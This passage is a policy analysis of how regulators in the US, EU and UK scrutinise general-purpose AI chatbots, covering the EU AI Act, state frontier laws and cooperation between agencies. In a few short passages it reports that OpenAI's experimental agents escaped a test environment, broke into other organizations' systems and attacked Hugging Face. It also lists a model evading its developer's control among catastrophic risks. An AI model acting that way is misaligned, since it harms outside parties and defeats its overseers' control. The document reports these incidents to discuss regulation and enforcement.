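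These actions make it hard to argue that officials are ignoring general-purpose AI. Its breadth may even attract their attention. Each extra use gives a chatbot more users and more ways to harm them, and according to the states' lawsuits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. An attorney general is much less likely to have heard of a small symptom checker. Film critics likewise wrote more reviews of films that spanned genres.

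Lawsuits and investigations are a poor substitute for the missing sectoral review. They usually begin after someone has been hurt, and they depend on an official choosing to act. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations against OpenAI. Even if Iowa wins, the court might find only that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and not decide how accurate a chatbot's advice on chest pain needs to be. The maker of a symptom checker may have to answer that question before selling its product.

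Such cases can still change products. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A similar agreement with OpenAI could affect more people than a medical regulator's decision about one specialized app.

### Other explanations for a gap

If sectoral regulators do examine general-purpose AI less than they should, the fact that it spans categories is only one possible reason. The right remedy depends on the cause, and might be more money for an agency that lacks staff or a new law for one that lacks authority.

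Regulators plausibly lack staff or expertise. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials may be writing cautiously because their technical knowledge is limited, and witnesses told British MPs that money was the main obstacle to regulating AI. But a shortage should reduce scrutiny of all AI products. It would affect general-purpose products more than narrow ones only if the general-purpose ones took more work to examine. They probably do, since a reviewer has to decide which of a chatbot's many uses to test. An overstretched agency might then drop the chatbot's review first, because of both the product's breadth and the agency's small budget.

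Deliberate deregulation explains some of the American evidence. The FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026, and bank regulators replaced theirs with a lighter version in April. But those changes also helped the makers of sleep trackers and conventional credit models. Deregulation alone would mean less scrutiny for everyone, although the bank regulators did single out generative AI for exclusion. A general preference for fewer rules also cannot explain the FTC's demands, which came under the same administration. According to Curi, that administration had become more aggressive toward AI companies after a series of safety incidents.

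Limits in the statutes probably best explain any lack of scrutiny in British finance, where the regulator may have no authority over a chatbot's developer. They explain less in American health care, where the FDA could arguably treat some consumer chatbots as devices but has mostly chosen not to.

Governments may also have good reasons to regulate uses instead of models, since the danger of an error depends on the use. Schwab and colleagues argue that the pattern in their 20 jurisdictions is better understood as a different design than as a failed attempt to govern models. Kenya cannot license a developer in California, but it can set conditions for the ministries and banks that use the developer's products. Of the 127 prohibitions in the map, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

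The drawback is that officials can enforce a rule about a model's use only once someone breaks it, whereas they can test its capabilities before release. The argument also holds only if regulators examine those uses. If an agency reviews a symptom checker but not a chatbot that gives the same advice to more people, it is regulating products by the purposes companies declare rather than by how people use them.

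Hung and colleagues also raise the possibility that officials are trying not to duplicate each other's work. From the outside, this is almost impossible to distinguish from neglect. Three agencies could each have a good reason to leave a chatbot to the other two, and then none of them would examine it.

In the health and finance cases, statutory limits and deliberate policy are better supported than confusion or inattention as explanations for limited scrutiny. But the lack of a fitting category may still contribute, because legislators may have written the limits for single-purpose products, and officials may find it easier to hold back from a product that isn't clearly their responsibility.

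### How to test for a category effect

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how much scrutiny general-purpose products and single-purpose products with the same use and risk have received. Such a comparison would distinguish between these explanations.

An easy first step would be to reread the 170 federal documents that mention health care and record whether each concerns general-purpose AI, single-purpose AI or both. That would correct the MIT study's most important limitation for this question, but it would still measure what officials write rather than what they examine.

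A fuller study could start with one regulator and one use, such as advice on whether symptoms need emergency care. It would compare general chatbots with dedicated symptom checkers, ideally including some checkers built on the same foundation models as the chatbots. If the regulator examined a checker but ignored a chatbot running on the same model, the novelty of the technology could not explain the difference.

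To measure risk, the researchers would give every product the same cases and have ordinary people ask the questions, as Bean and colleagues did. They would also need to know how many people use each product for this purpose. Suppose a symptom checker gives dangerous advice in 5% of 100,000 conversations and a chatbot does so in 2% of a million. The chatbot is safer per conversation but gives dangerous advice 20,000 times, compared with 5,000 times for the symptom checker. The study should report both measures, because "the same risk" could mean either one.

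The researchers would then use public records requests to learn whether the agency had opened a file on each product, what evidence it had asked for and how long any review took. Failure to open a file would indicate neglect, while slower or harsher decisions on products that had performed equally well would indicate a penalty. The researchers would need to count investigations by other agencies separately, so that a large privacy case did not hide the absence of a medical review.

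Several further comparisons could help to rule out the rival explanations:

- Lawyers who did not know what the agency had done could judge whether it had equal authority over both products. If the gap disappeared among the pairs where it did, the statute would be the likely cause.
- If staffing were the problem, the gap should grow when the agency was unusually busy. Ferguson and Carnabuci used changes in workload in a similar way in their study of patent applications.
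- If deregulation were the cause, scrutiny of single-purpose products should have fallen at the same time.
- If the agency had really chosen to regulate uses, it should examine a general chatbot once it had good evidence that many people relied on it for medical advice.

The main weakness of this design is that few general chatbots are widely used. Each is also far more famous than any symptom checker, so the two groups would never match perfectly.

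An experiment with officials would avoid that problem. Each official would read a file on an invented product. All the files would give the same test results, user numbers and complaints, but half would describe the product as a dedicated symptom checker and half as a general assistant that people often ask about symptoms. The officials would then say whether they would open an inquiry and what evidence they would request. Any difference between the two groups' answers would come from the description.

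Within each group, half the officials could also read a note confirming that the agency had full authority over the product. If the note removed the difference between the groups, doubt about the agency's authority would explain that difference better than the product's breadth would.

If 60% of officials would open an inquiry into the symptom checker and 40% into the general assistant, a standard calculation suggests that the experiment would need about 190 officials to detect the difference reliably. It would need roughly 750 to show that the legal note removed a gap of that size. Few outside researchers could recruit that many medical reviewers, so an agency would probably have to run the study itself or with its counterparts in other countries.

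## Does horizontal AI regulation close the gap?

Horizontal regulation, meaning rules that apply to AI in whatever sector people use it, closes only part of the gap. Officials no longer have to decide which field a chatbot belongs to. The best-known example, the European Union's AI Act, gives the European Commission's AI Office authority over the developers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. But the Act has its own categories, mostly based on what a product is for, and a general chatbot fits them about as badly as it fits a medical regulator's categories.

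### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI by the risk of its use. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes the four levels of risk in force today. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Uses such as credit scoring, sorting CVs and robot-assisted surgery are "high-risk", and providers of AI for them must meet detailed requirements, including on testing, documentation and human oversight. Some other products only have to be identified as AI, and most face no specific requirements.

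An official can't place a product at one of these levels without knowing its purpose. General-purpose AI is hard to place because it has no specific purpose, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for it. A company would have had few duties if it sold a text generator with no stated use, even if its customers included banks and hospitals.

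European governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT became popular. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a draft that extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses. A developer could avoid those requirements by excluding all such uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Disclaimers would therefore have mattered much as they do in British device law.

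ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act with separate provisions for foundation models. According to Gstrein and colleagues, Parliament wanted to cover the whole chain from developer to finished product, so that developers would look for faults such as language bias early, whatever product the model ended up in. General-purpose AI was among the most controversial subjects in the final negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The compromise dropped the term "foundation model" and gave general-purpose models their own chapter.

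European legislators dealt with a product that fitted none of their categories by adding another, as Congress did for dietary supplements. Unlike the American category, which brought lighter treatment, the European one brought extra duties.

### What developers of general-purpose models must do

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer sells it. The provider of any such model must:

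- keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The duty to inform other companies addresses a problem in health, finance and transport, where product makers often cannot find out how the underlying model works. In the United States, the FDA has only suggested a voluntary file for this purpose.

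"Systemic risk" means, roughly, a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale through the products built on them. Harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights can count. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

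Officials cannot measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. The same model trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it.

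A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's abilities and number of users.

A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, but it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. The two models in the example might give equally bad advice about chest pain, but the Act presumes systemic risk for only one of them.

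### When does a general-purpose system count as high-risk?

The older categories still apply to products built on a model, and the Act calls these products "systems". A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. Much medical AI will qualify this way. A system can also be high-risk because the Act lists its intended purpose. The listed purposes include credit scoring, hiring, pricing life and health insurance, and emergency patient triage.

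Intended purpose means much the same here as it does to the MHRA. If a general chatbot's maker specifies none of the listed uses, the chatbot is normally not high-risk, even if people use it for one of them every day.

Another company can change that. Suppose a software firm takes a general chatbot and sells it to hospitals for sorting emergency patients. By giving the system a high-risk purpose, the firm becomes its legal provider and takes on the duties that follow. The original maker is no longer the provider of that version. (The firm does not usually become the provider of the underlying model as well. The Commission's guidelines reserve that for very large modifications, roughly those that use more than a third of the computing power of the original training.)

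This rule gives responsibility to the company that knows about the hospital, although that company may be unable to inspect the chatbot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, is meant to help by requiring the original maker to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Authorities can fine a company that refuses.

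The regulation kept an exception for makers that have clearly specified that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore be enough to avoid the new duties. Companies that supply only a model have less room to avoid them, because they must agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on what information and access that maker needs. This applies even to free, open-source general-purpose models.

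None of these rules applies when someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain. That person has not put a new product on the market, and the Act's duties for people who use AI don't cover personal, non-professional use.

### Medical devices, cars and aircraft

Unlike for vehicles, the Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to medical devices, and companies will show that they meet them as part of the assessment that device law already requires. An independent assessor will check a medical chatbot against both sets of rules. To reduce duplication, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

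Most of the Act has never applied directly to cars and aircraft, which stay under their existing approval systems. Legislators expect those systems to adopt corresponding requirements in time. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules about AI safety components, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the same sectoral treatment, because applying both the Act and machinery law might have created overlaps. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

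The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system that only assists the user or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This probably excludes a dashboard chatbot that chooses music, but not one that lets the driver direct the car by voice.

### What the Act requires of a general chatbot

A general chatbot may answer questions about chest pain, a pension and a warning light. Under the EU AI Act, its developer must document the underlying model and, if it is one of the leading models, test it for systemic risk. The chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. If one company or group makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office generally supervises both. The exceptions include regulated products, such as medical devices, and certain systems provided by financial institutions.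 The Act closes an important gap in authority because an official can demand documents from the developer without first proving that its chatbot is a medical device.

The developer does not, however, have to show that the chatbot's advice is accurate. How much this matters depends on what the Act requires of a specialized product with the same use:

- **Chest pain.** A company that sells a tool for deciding whether symptoms need emergency care will usually have to meet the high-risk requirements. The developer of a general chatbot will not, unless it gives the chatbot that purpose. The Act therefore repeats the difference in scrutiny that already exists in device law.
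- **The pension.** Pension advice is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act is no stricter with an automated pension adviser. Any difference between the adviser and the chatbot comes from financial law.
- **The warning light.** An app that only explains car faults would not normally be high-risk either, so here the chatbot gets no easier treatment.

Officials might still reach medical answers through the duties on systemic risk. Dangerous advice to millions of people could harm public health, which the definition of systemic risk mentions. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and weak models also give bad medical advice. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and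 harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which could include bad medical advice, but the code does not make it a priority.

European legislators have shown that they can regulate a general product without relying on its stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also any other system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

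A similar rule could require chatbot developers to have reasonable safeguards for medical emergencies, since they can easily foresee that users will ask about them. Enforcement would be harder because an official can usually recognize a banned image by looking at it, but whether an answer about chest pain was bad may depend on details the patient left out.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission proposed the amending package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The dates below are from the regulation and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026.

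| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules |
| December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
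| August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

The package postponed the requirements for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. But she objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI, so she probably would not want the original rules to apply sooner.

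As a result, the Act's duties for general-purpose models are enforceable well before its requirements for specialized medical AI. Device law applies to medical devices in the meantime, so the earlier enforcement doesn't mean that general chatbots now get more scrutiny than those devices.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

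The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI had broken into other organizations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by Euronews. In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or recalled a model.

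According to Bot Mutiny, the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These subjects do not include the accuracy of medical or financial answers. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

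Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October the Commission was still drafting procedural rules, including when the time limit for fines restarts and how companies may see the evidence against them (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). National authorities, which will enforce many of the high-risk rules, were also behind schedule. By March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their official contact points, which were due in August 2025 (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

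### Are rules for models too shallow?

Even if the AI Office had all the staff it needed, some researchers would doubt that a model is the right thing to regulate. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules aimed at general-purpose AI tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

There is a good argument for horizontal regulation of AI made for one task. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants work in different fields, but they all help someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raise similar concerns, such as discrimination and the lack of an explanation, which a single law can address in every sector.

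Horizontal regulation does not carry over to general-purpose models, because their uses have no common objective. A model that writes children's stories may produce unsuitable material. A lawyer who uses the same model may get invented court cases or expose a client's secrets, and a programmer may get code with security flaws. A rule that covers all these uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. It is left with mostly technical criteria, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm. They recommend regulating uses and effects, and using technical thresholds sparingly.

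Testing has the same weakness. Unlike a credit model, a general-purpose model has no single outcome to check its answers against, so evaluators test broad abilities like reasoning, often with questions unlike those in real use. The results can overstate how well a model works in practice. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, the models did much better alone than when ordinary people used them.

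The AI Act's handling of the chest pain case supports this criticism. The general duties cover every use of a model but do not require evidence that it is good enough for any particular use. The criticism is less convincing for the systemic risk duties, which require developers to test for specific dangers and reduce them.

Supporters of rules for models can also reply that some risks arise in the model itself, where no sectoral regulator would see them. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network is dangerous in almost any product. Medical and banking regulators are not responsible for checking for that ability, and Schwab and colleagues found hardly any sectoral rules on evaluating the foundation model.

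After OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Some ordinary faults also begin in the model. For example, a model's tendency to agree with whatever a user suggests can affect medical, financial and driving products. Each product maker can try to correct this separately, but the developer may be able to fix it once for every product.

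Wang and colleagues' objection is therefore strong for medical and financial errors, which depend heavily on who is asking and why, but much weaker for cyberattacks and weapons. A model-level law can deal with dangers that do not depend on how the model is used, but it would need additional rules to set a standard for advice about chest pain.

### Making developers manage their own risks

A legislature cannot list every use of a chatbot and write a test for each, but it can require the developer to look for the important ones. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation. The law requires a company to identify the risks in its operations, make a plan to control them, follow the plan and keep records. The regulator checks whether the plan is good enough and whether the company follows it.

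Food safety law often requires companies to plan how they will control their own risks. A company that makes ready meals must identify where bacteria could get in or multiply, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record that it met them. Inspectors examine the plan and the records, so the government does not need a separate rule for every recipe. Banks' model risk management is similar, as are the safety management systems required by the new UN rules for automated driving. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum have proposed this approach for AI, which they consider too varied and changeable for fixed rules.

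Developers who sign the European code of practice already write their own safety frameworks for systemic risk, which the AI Office can examine. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the part of the code that requires a developer to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This prevents a safety team from being responsible for a risk it has no means to test for.

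The European code covers only systemic risks, but a wider version could suit general chatbots well. Developers can find out what people ask much more easily than regulators can. A law could require the developer of a widely used chatbot to identify its common high-stakes uses, test them with ordinary people and correct serious faults. If 2% of conversations were about symptoms, the developer would need a plan for medical questions, even if it had never declared a medical purpose.

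The main danger is that the company designs a plan to suit itself. It might choose easy tests or set a generous limit for acceptable errors, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to notice. An evaluation unit of 36 people would struggle to do this if every large developer submitted plans for dozens of uses. Developers also have a commercial reason to let their chatbots answer freely, so a regulator could not rely on them to decide when a chatbot should refuse. Minimum standards for the most serious uses, together with independent audits, would reduce this problem. Europe still lacks formal standards for general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, and following the code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

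### American laws on frontier developers

Several American states also require developers to manage their own risks, but only very severe ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns.

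New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits should make it harder for a company to publish a safety plan and then ignore it.

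These laws do little about bad advice. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. If a chatbot wrongly told a thousand people with chest pain to stay at home, each case would probably be a separate incident, and none would involve the listed conduct. Bad pension advice would fall outside the definition for the same reasons, however much money people lost in total.

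There is a reasonable case for such narrow laws, because legislators can define a few extreme dangers more easily than every harmful answer, and the revenue limit spares small companies the main duties. But SB 53 would not have given Iowa a standard for judging ChatGPT's medical advice, so general consumer law matters a great deal in that case. An auditor in Illinois could presumably confirm that a developer had followed its plan for biological weapons without checking any of its chatbot's answers about chest pain.

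## Can coordination among agencies close the gap?

The AI Act gives officials power over a chatbot's developer but no standard for judging the chatbot's advice about chest pain. A medical regulator could write that standard but may have no power over the developer. If agencies worked together, each might supply what the others lack, perhaps without a new law, but only if at least one of them already has the legal power the case requires.

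### Four ways to share the work

American agencies have long shared responsibilities. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives the example of food safety, which involved 15 federal agencies. Congress sometimes divides authority as a compromise between lawmakers who want different things. It also does so by accident, as it adds new powers to old ones over the decades.

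Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging the agencies works. A merger can leave the same disputes running between departments of one agency. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined parts of more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over who handled drug trafficking continued.

Freeman and Rossi sort the alternatives into four groups, beginning with consultation. The weakest laws merely permit it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for instance, "may consult" other agencies before it registers a pesticide. The Endangered Species Act imposes a much stronger duty, requiring an agency that plans a major project to consult the federal wildlife agencies. If the agency ignores their advice, it risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice works almost like a veto. Consultation brings in expertise that the deciding agency lacks, but a strong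 duty to consult also lets other agencies delay the decision.

A duty of this kind might have changed what happened in Italy in 2023. If the data protection authority had been required to consult a medical regulator before letting ChatGPT resume, someone would at least have asked about its medical answers.

Agencies can also sign agreements, usually called memoranda of understanding, on who takes the lead and what information they share. These agreements are easy to write and revise, but courts generally cannot enforce them. Outsiders also may not know they exist, so Freeman and Rossi want agencies to make them more visible.

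Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, which meant that carmakers might face EPA limits on emissions as well as NHTSA's standards for fuel economy. A car that burns less fuel emits less carbon dioxide, and in 2010 the agencies issued matching standards so that a carmaker could design one range of cars to satisfy both. Writing a joint rule takes a lot of staff time, since the agencies have to agree on the data and the legal reasoning, but it spares companies conflicting demands and makes it hard for either agency to back out alone. Joint rules are fairly common, and American agencies issued almost 3,000 between 1997 and 2016.

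The last group is central oversight, in which the White House reviews agencies' rules or sets up a council to make them cooperate. A president can pressure an agency that would rather not take part. But presidents have limited time, Congress may resist, and the next president may lose interest.

Freeman and Rossi conclude that coordination will often bring substantial benefits, including lower costs for government and companies, better-informed decisions and less risk that agencies drift from what Congress intended. They base this on legal analysis and examples, and did not measure results across many agencies. In a reply, *The More the Merrier*, Biber calls for much more empirical research on when agencies want to cooperate and when someone has to push them to.

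### Agencies cannot pool powers they don't have

All these tools were designed for agencies that already have authority over some part of a problem, so they suit overlaps in authority much better than gaps.

Suppose the British regulators for medicine, finance and data protection meet to discuss a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims and is not in the financial advice business. The data protection regulator can ask how the company handles personal information. But if none of the three can require clinical evidence from the developer, signing a memorandum to work together would not give them that power.

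Meeting could still help regulators find a power that one of them had overlooked. Mills recommends that the FCA strengthen its agreements with agencies whose powers extend beyond the financial perimeter, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. If a chatbot misled people about their right to compensation, the CMA might be able to act where the FCA could not. Regulators could also list the gaps for ministers. That would be useful in Britain, where the minister for AI had not seen any review of them.

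Well-coordinated agencies can also agree not to regulate something. The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the CFTC settled their dispute over swaps in November 1999, when their working group recommended that Congress exclude most privately negotiated swaps from the CFTC's authority. Congress did so the following year.

Even when agencies' responsibilities overlap, there is no guarantee that any of them will act. Biber notes that scholars disagree about whether overlap encourages agencies to leave work to each other or protects the public when one of them fails. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that when Congress gives two agencies the same job, the most common result is that one abdicates it. Biber suggests that much depends on an agency's internal culture, including whether its staff see the new task as part of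 their mission. For example, doctors at a medical regulator might be keen to examine a chatbot's advice on chest pain, while a data protection lawyer might reasonably consider that another agency's job.

### The FDA's rule for mixed products

The FDA has decades of experience with products that span its categories. It has separate centres for drugs, devices and biological products such as vaccines, each with different requirements. A drug-eluting stent belongs partly to two of these categories, because it is a device that holds an artery open and also releases a drug.

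Since 1990, American law has required the FDA to assign such a combination product to a lead centre according to its "primary mode of action", which the agency's regulations define as the action expected to contribute most to the product's overall therapeutic effect. A stent's main job is to keep the artery open, so the device centre leads the review and consults the drug centre. If a surgeon implants a disc mainly to deliver chemotherapy, the drug centre leads.

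Some products, such as a contact lens that corrects vision and releases a glaucoma drug, have two independent actions, and neither is clearly primary. The FDA assigns such a product to the centre that already handles combination products with similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If no centre does, the FDA chooses the one with the most expertise in the most significant safety and effectiveness questions the product raises.

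A company that isn't sure which FDA centre should regulate its product can ask the agency to decide, and must say which centre it would prefer. If the agency doesn't answer within 60 days, the company's preference stands. The deadline prevents a product from waiting indefinitely while the centres argue over it.

The rule has not ended arguments about categories. The French company Prevor makes a liquid that workers spray on their skin after a chemical splash. Prevor said the liquid worked mainly by washing the chemical away, which would make it a device, but the FDA classified it as a drug because it also neutralizes the chemical. A federal court rejected the agency's reasoning in 2012 and again in 2014. Companies care about the classification because the requirements for a drug are usually more expensive to meet.

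A general chatbot's primary mode of action is hard to identify. If it is the most common use, it is probably something like writing or answering everyday questions, which no safety regulator covers. If it is the use that could do the most harm, medicine is a strong candidate. But then a medical regulator would lead on a product that people use mostly for other things, and would have to judge, for example, its pension advice. A chatbot's main action also changes with the question, unlike that of a stent, which does the same job in every patient.

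Lawmakers could apply the rule to each use of a chatbot instead of the whole product. The medical regulator would lead on symptoms and the financial regulator on pensions. A few questions would still involve both, such as whether a cancer patient should draw a pension early. For those, the FDA's fallback test is more useful than trying to identify a primary action, because it gives the lead to the agency that best understands the most serious risk.

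The FDA's rule has an important advantage that a chatbot rule would lack. Every combination product is made of things the agency already regulates, and all the centres belong to the same agency. The rule assigns a reviewer to a product that the law already requires someone to review. The law might not require anyone to review a chatbot with no declared medical purpose.

### Britain's digital regulators

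Britain has the best-documented body for coordinating regulators on AI. The CMA, Ofcom (the communications and online safety regulator) and the data protection regulator launched the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the need for coordination with an example from one of the forum's papers, in which a single AI shopping assistant could raise concerns under data protection, financial, online safety and consumer law at once.

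The forum is small, with around 20 full-time staff according to an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, cited in Rijo (2026), *DRCF*. Its members split the budget equally, and in 2022–23 the data protection regulator contributed £81,754 and lent it three staff, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. That implies a total budget of about £327,000 that year, not counting the loaned staff.

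The DRCF also has no power over its members. It describes itself as a voluntary forum without a statutory remit, and any member can leave by giving notice. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving it a legal basis, an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between members. The government refused in March 2022, arguing, as Rijo reports, that this might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability". The concern is fair because Parliament gave each regulator its own duties and holds each responsible for them. But the refusal leaves the forum unable to act when one member disagrees.

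From April 2024 the forum ran a year-long trial of a free advice service for companies, the AI and Digital Hub. A company could describe its product and get one informal answer covering several regulators' rules. For each case, one regulator led the drafting and every regulator involved had to approve the result. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports the results:

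| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Companies given a full response | 9 |
| Companies given partial help | 11 |
| Target time for a response | 8 weeks (56 days) |
| Actual time for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

The service cost about £63,000 for each of the 20 companies it helped. That included setup and advertising, so a permanent version should cost less per case. The forum also published eight anonymized case studies that other companies can use. The delays arose partly because members had different procedures for approving advice, some regulators were still writing the relevant policies, and applicants often needed help working out what to ask.

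The independent evaluation by the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services was broadly favourable. Companies said they understood the rules better and felt more confident, and one decided to make Britain a priority market. Regulators said they had learned to work together more easily. The evaluators recommended continuing the service with a modest expansion, simpler applications and more flexible deadlines.

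The evaluators drew on interviews, documents and feedback, mostly from people who had run or used the service. They could show that companies liked the advice, but not whether any product became safer. The service was also open only to companies whose questions involved at least two of the forum's members. This excluded any company whose product fell under none of them, the kind of product most likely to escape scrutiny.

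The forum then changed its approach with a successor service, launched in October 2025, that examines one theme at a time. The DRCF (2026) reports that it held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables on the first theme, AI agents, and that companies asked for more consistency across regulators. The government had meanwhile given the forum £800,000 to build a prototype online library of digital regulation, according to MLex's *‘One-stop shop’ digital regulation resource in UK gets fresh funding* (2025). Both projects should help companies that want to follow the rules, but neither involves examining products.

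In the autumn of 2026 the regulators turned to general-purpose products more directly. On 30 October the four published a joint DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about their work and what they expected of the companies. Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint in *Latest Agentic Score* that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". A week later, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

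These are useful signs of attention, and a company can no longer easily say it didn't know the law applied to its agent. The letter also shows the limits of the approach, because four regulators were still asking some companies to talk to them about products already on the market or close to it. Loosemore thinks the government is further behind, because no senior figure has published a position on how people's AI agents may use public services.

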